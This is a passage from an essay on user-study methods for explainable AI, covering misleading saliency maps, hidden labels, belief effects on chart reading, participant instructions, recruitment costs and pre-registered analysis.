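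A saliency map can also suggest a bias that the model doesn't have. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained one model to rely on a hospital's tag in X-rays of hands and another to ignore it. When an image contained the tag, maps for the second model often highlighted it anyway. If a study used such a map as a control, viewers who reported that the model used the tag would be correctly reading a misleading map. Researchers therefore need to check the control display as well as the control model.

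Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend models that classify dog breeds. Only some participants were told which faults to look for. Among people who saw no explanations, this information lowered the median rating of the sound model from 4 to 3 on a five-point scale and left the faulty model at 4. Medians are crude, but the result illustrates how asking a leading question too early can make people warier of a sound model.

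### Other safeguards and their costs

Removing labels stops people from answering from general knowledge, which is why the HIVE researchers hid the names of bird species. In *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022) used labels to measure the effect of belief directly. People estimated correlations in scatterplots labelled "X" and "Y", then in the same plots with labels such as gun ownership and violent crime. For each extra point of belief in the relationship on a seven-point scale, their estimates with real labels rose by about 0.02 relative to their estimates with letters, or roughly 0.14 across the whole scale. A separate group saw letters both times, and their results showed that the passage of time wasn't the cause.

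The same method would work for portraits labelled "job A" and "job B". But people can't recognise a stereotype about felons if they don't know which portrait shows a felon, so this version tests only whether they can see the difference between the portraits. Explanations can also reveal hidden labels. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict a classifier's answers with the category names hidden, and the "explanation" that worked best merely named the hidden category.

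If a display keeps its labels but contradicts common expectations, viewers who guess from the labels will get it wrong. For example, if a model draws convicts with the lightest skin and a viewer reports the darkest, the answer probably came from the viewer's beliefs. Few real models behave like this, so researchers have to build one, and they should tell participants this afterwards to avoid leaving them with a false idea of what AI models do. They also have to score answers by what the model does rather than by what is true in the world. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) does this by measuring how often people correctly predict a model's choice of bird separately from how often they correctly identify the bird.

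An easier approach is to give participants clear instructions. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, told participants to predict a "robot's" answers and not to give their own. Participants predicted better with the robot's explanations than without them, but the explanations came in the second phase, so practice may have helped. González and colleagues' participants showed that instructions can't guarantee people will set their own answers aside.

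Asking about beliefs beforehand can make people think about bias, but asking afterwards measures beliefs that the display may have changed. Xiong and colleagues' participants were more inclined to believe that the number of lawyers is related to rainfall if they answered after seeing a chart of it (2.2 on the seven-point scale, compared with 1.6 before). The effect of belief on their estimates was almost the same either way, which is some evidence that asking first does little harm. Researchers could also ask only half of the participants beforehand and check whether the other half respond differently to the display.

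Recruiting people with opposed beliefs makes a test of confirmation bias much more informative, since researchers can learn little about doubters from a sample in which nearly everyone expects image generators to be biased. But it can be expensive, because if one person in five is a doubter, researchers have to screen 1,000 people to find 200. Doubters and believers will also differ in politics, education and much else. Random assignment makes the comparison between displays fair within each group, but it can't show that belief caused a difference between the groups.

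Testing people again after a month would show whether they remember the pattern or go back to what they expected. If a third of them don't return, a study that needs 200 people at the end has to start with 300, and those who come back may be unusually interested in AI. The first questionnaire may also help people remember, so some participants should answer only the later one.

Fixing the analysis in advance is inexpensive, but it gives researchers less freedom. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends it, along with comparison groups that see random explanations. In González and colleagues' experiment, the ranking of methods for the good model depended on whether the practice questions were dropped, so someone who made that choice after seeing the data could recommend either method. With a plan written beforehand, researchers would have to specify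 how many questions count as practice. If people turned out to need more, the researchers would still have to report the planned result and test the new cut-off on other participants.
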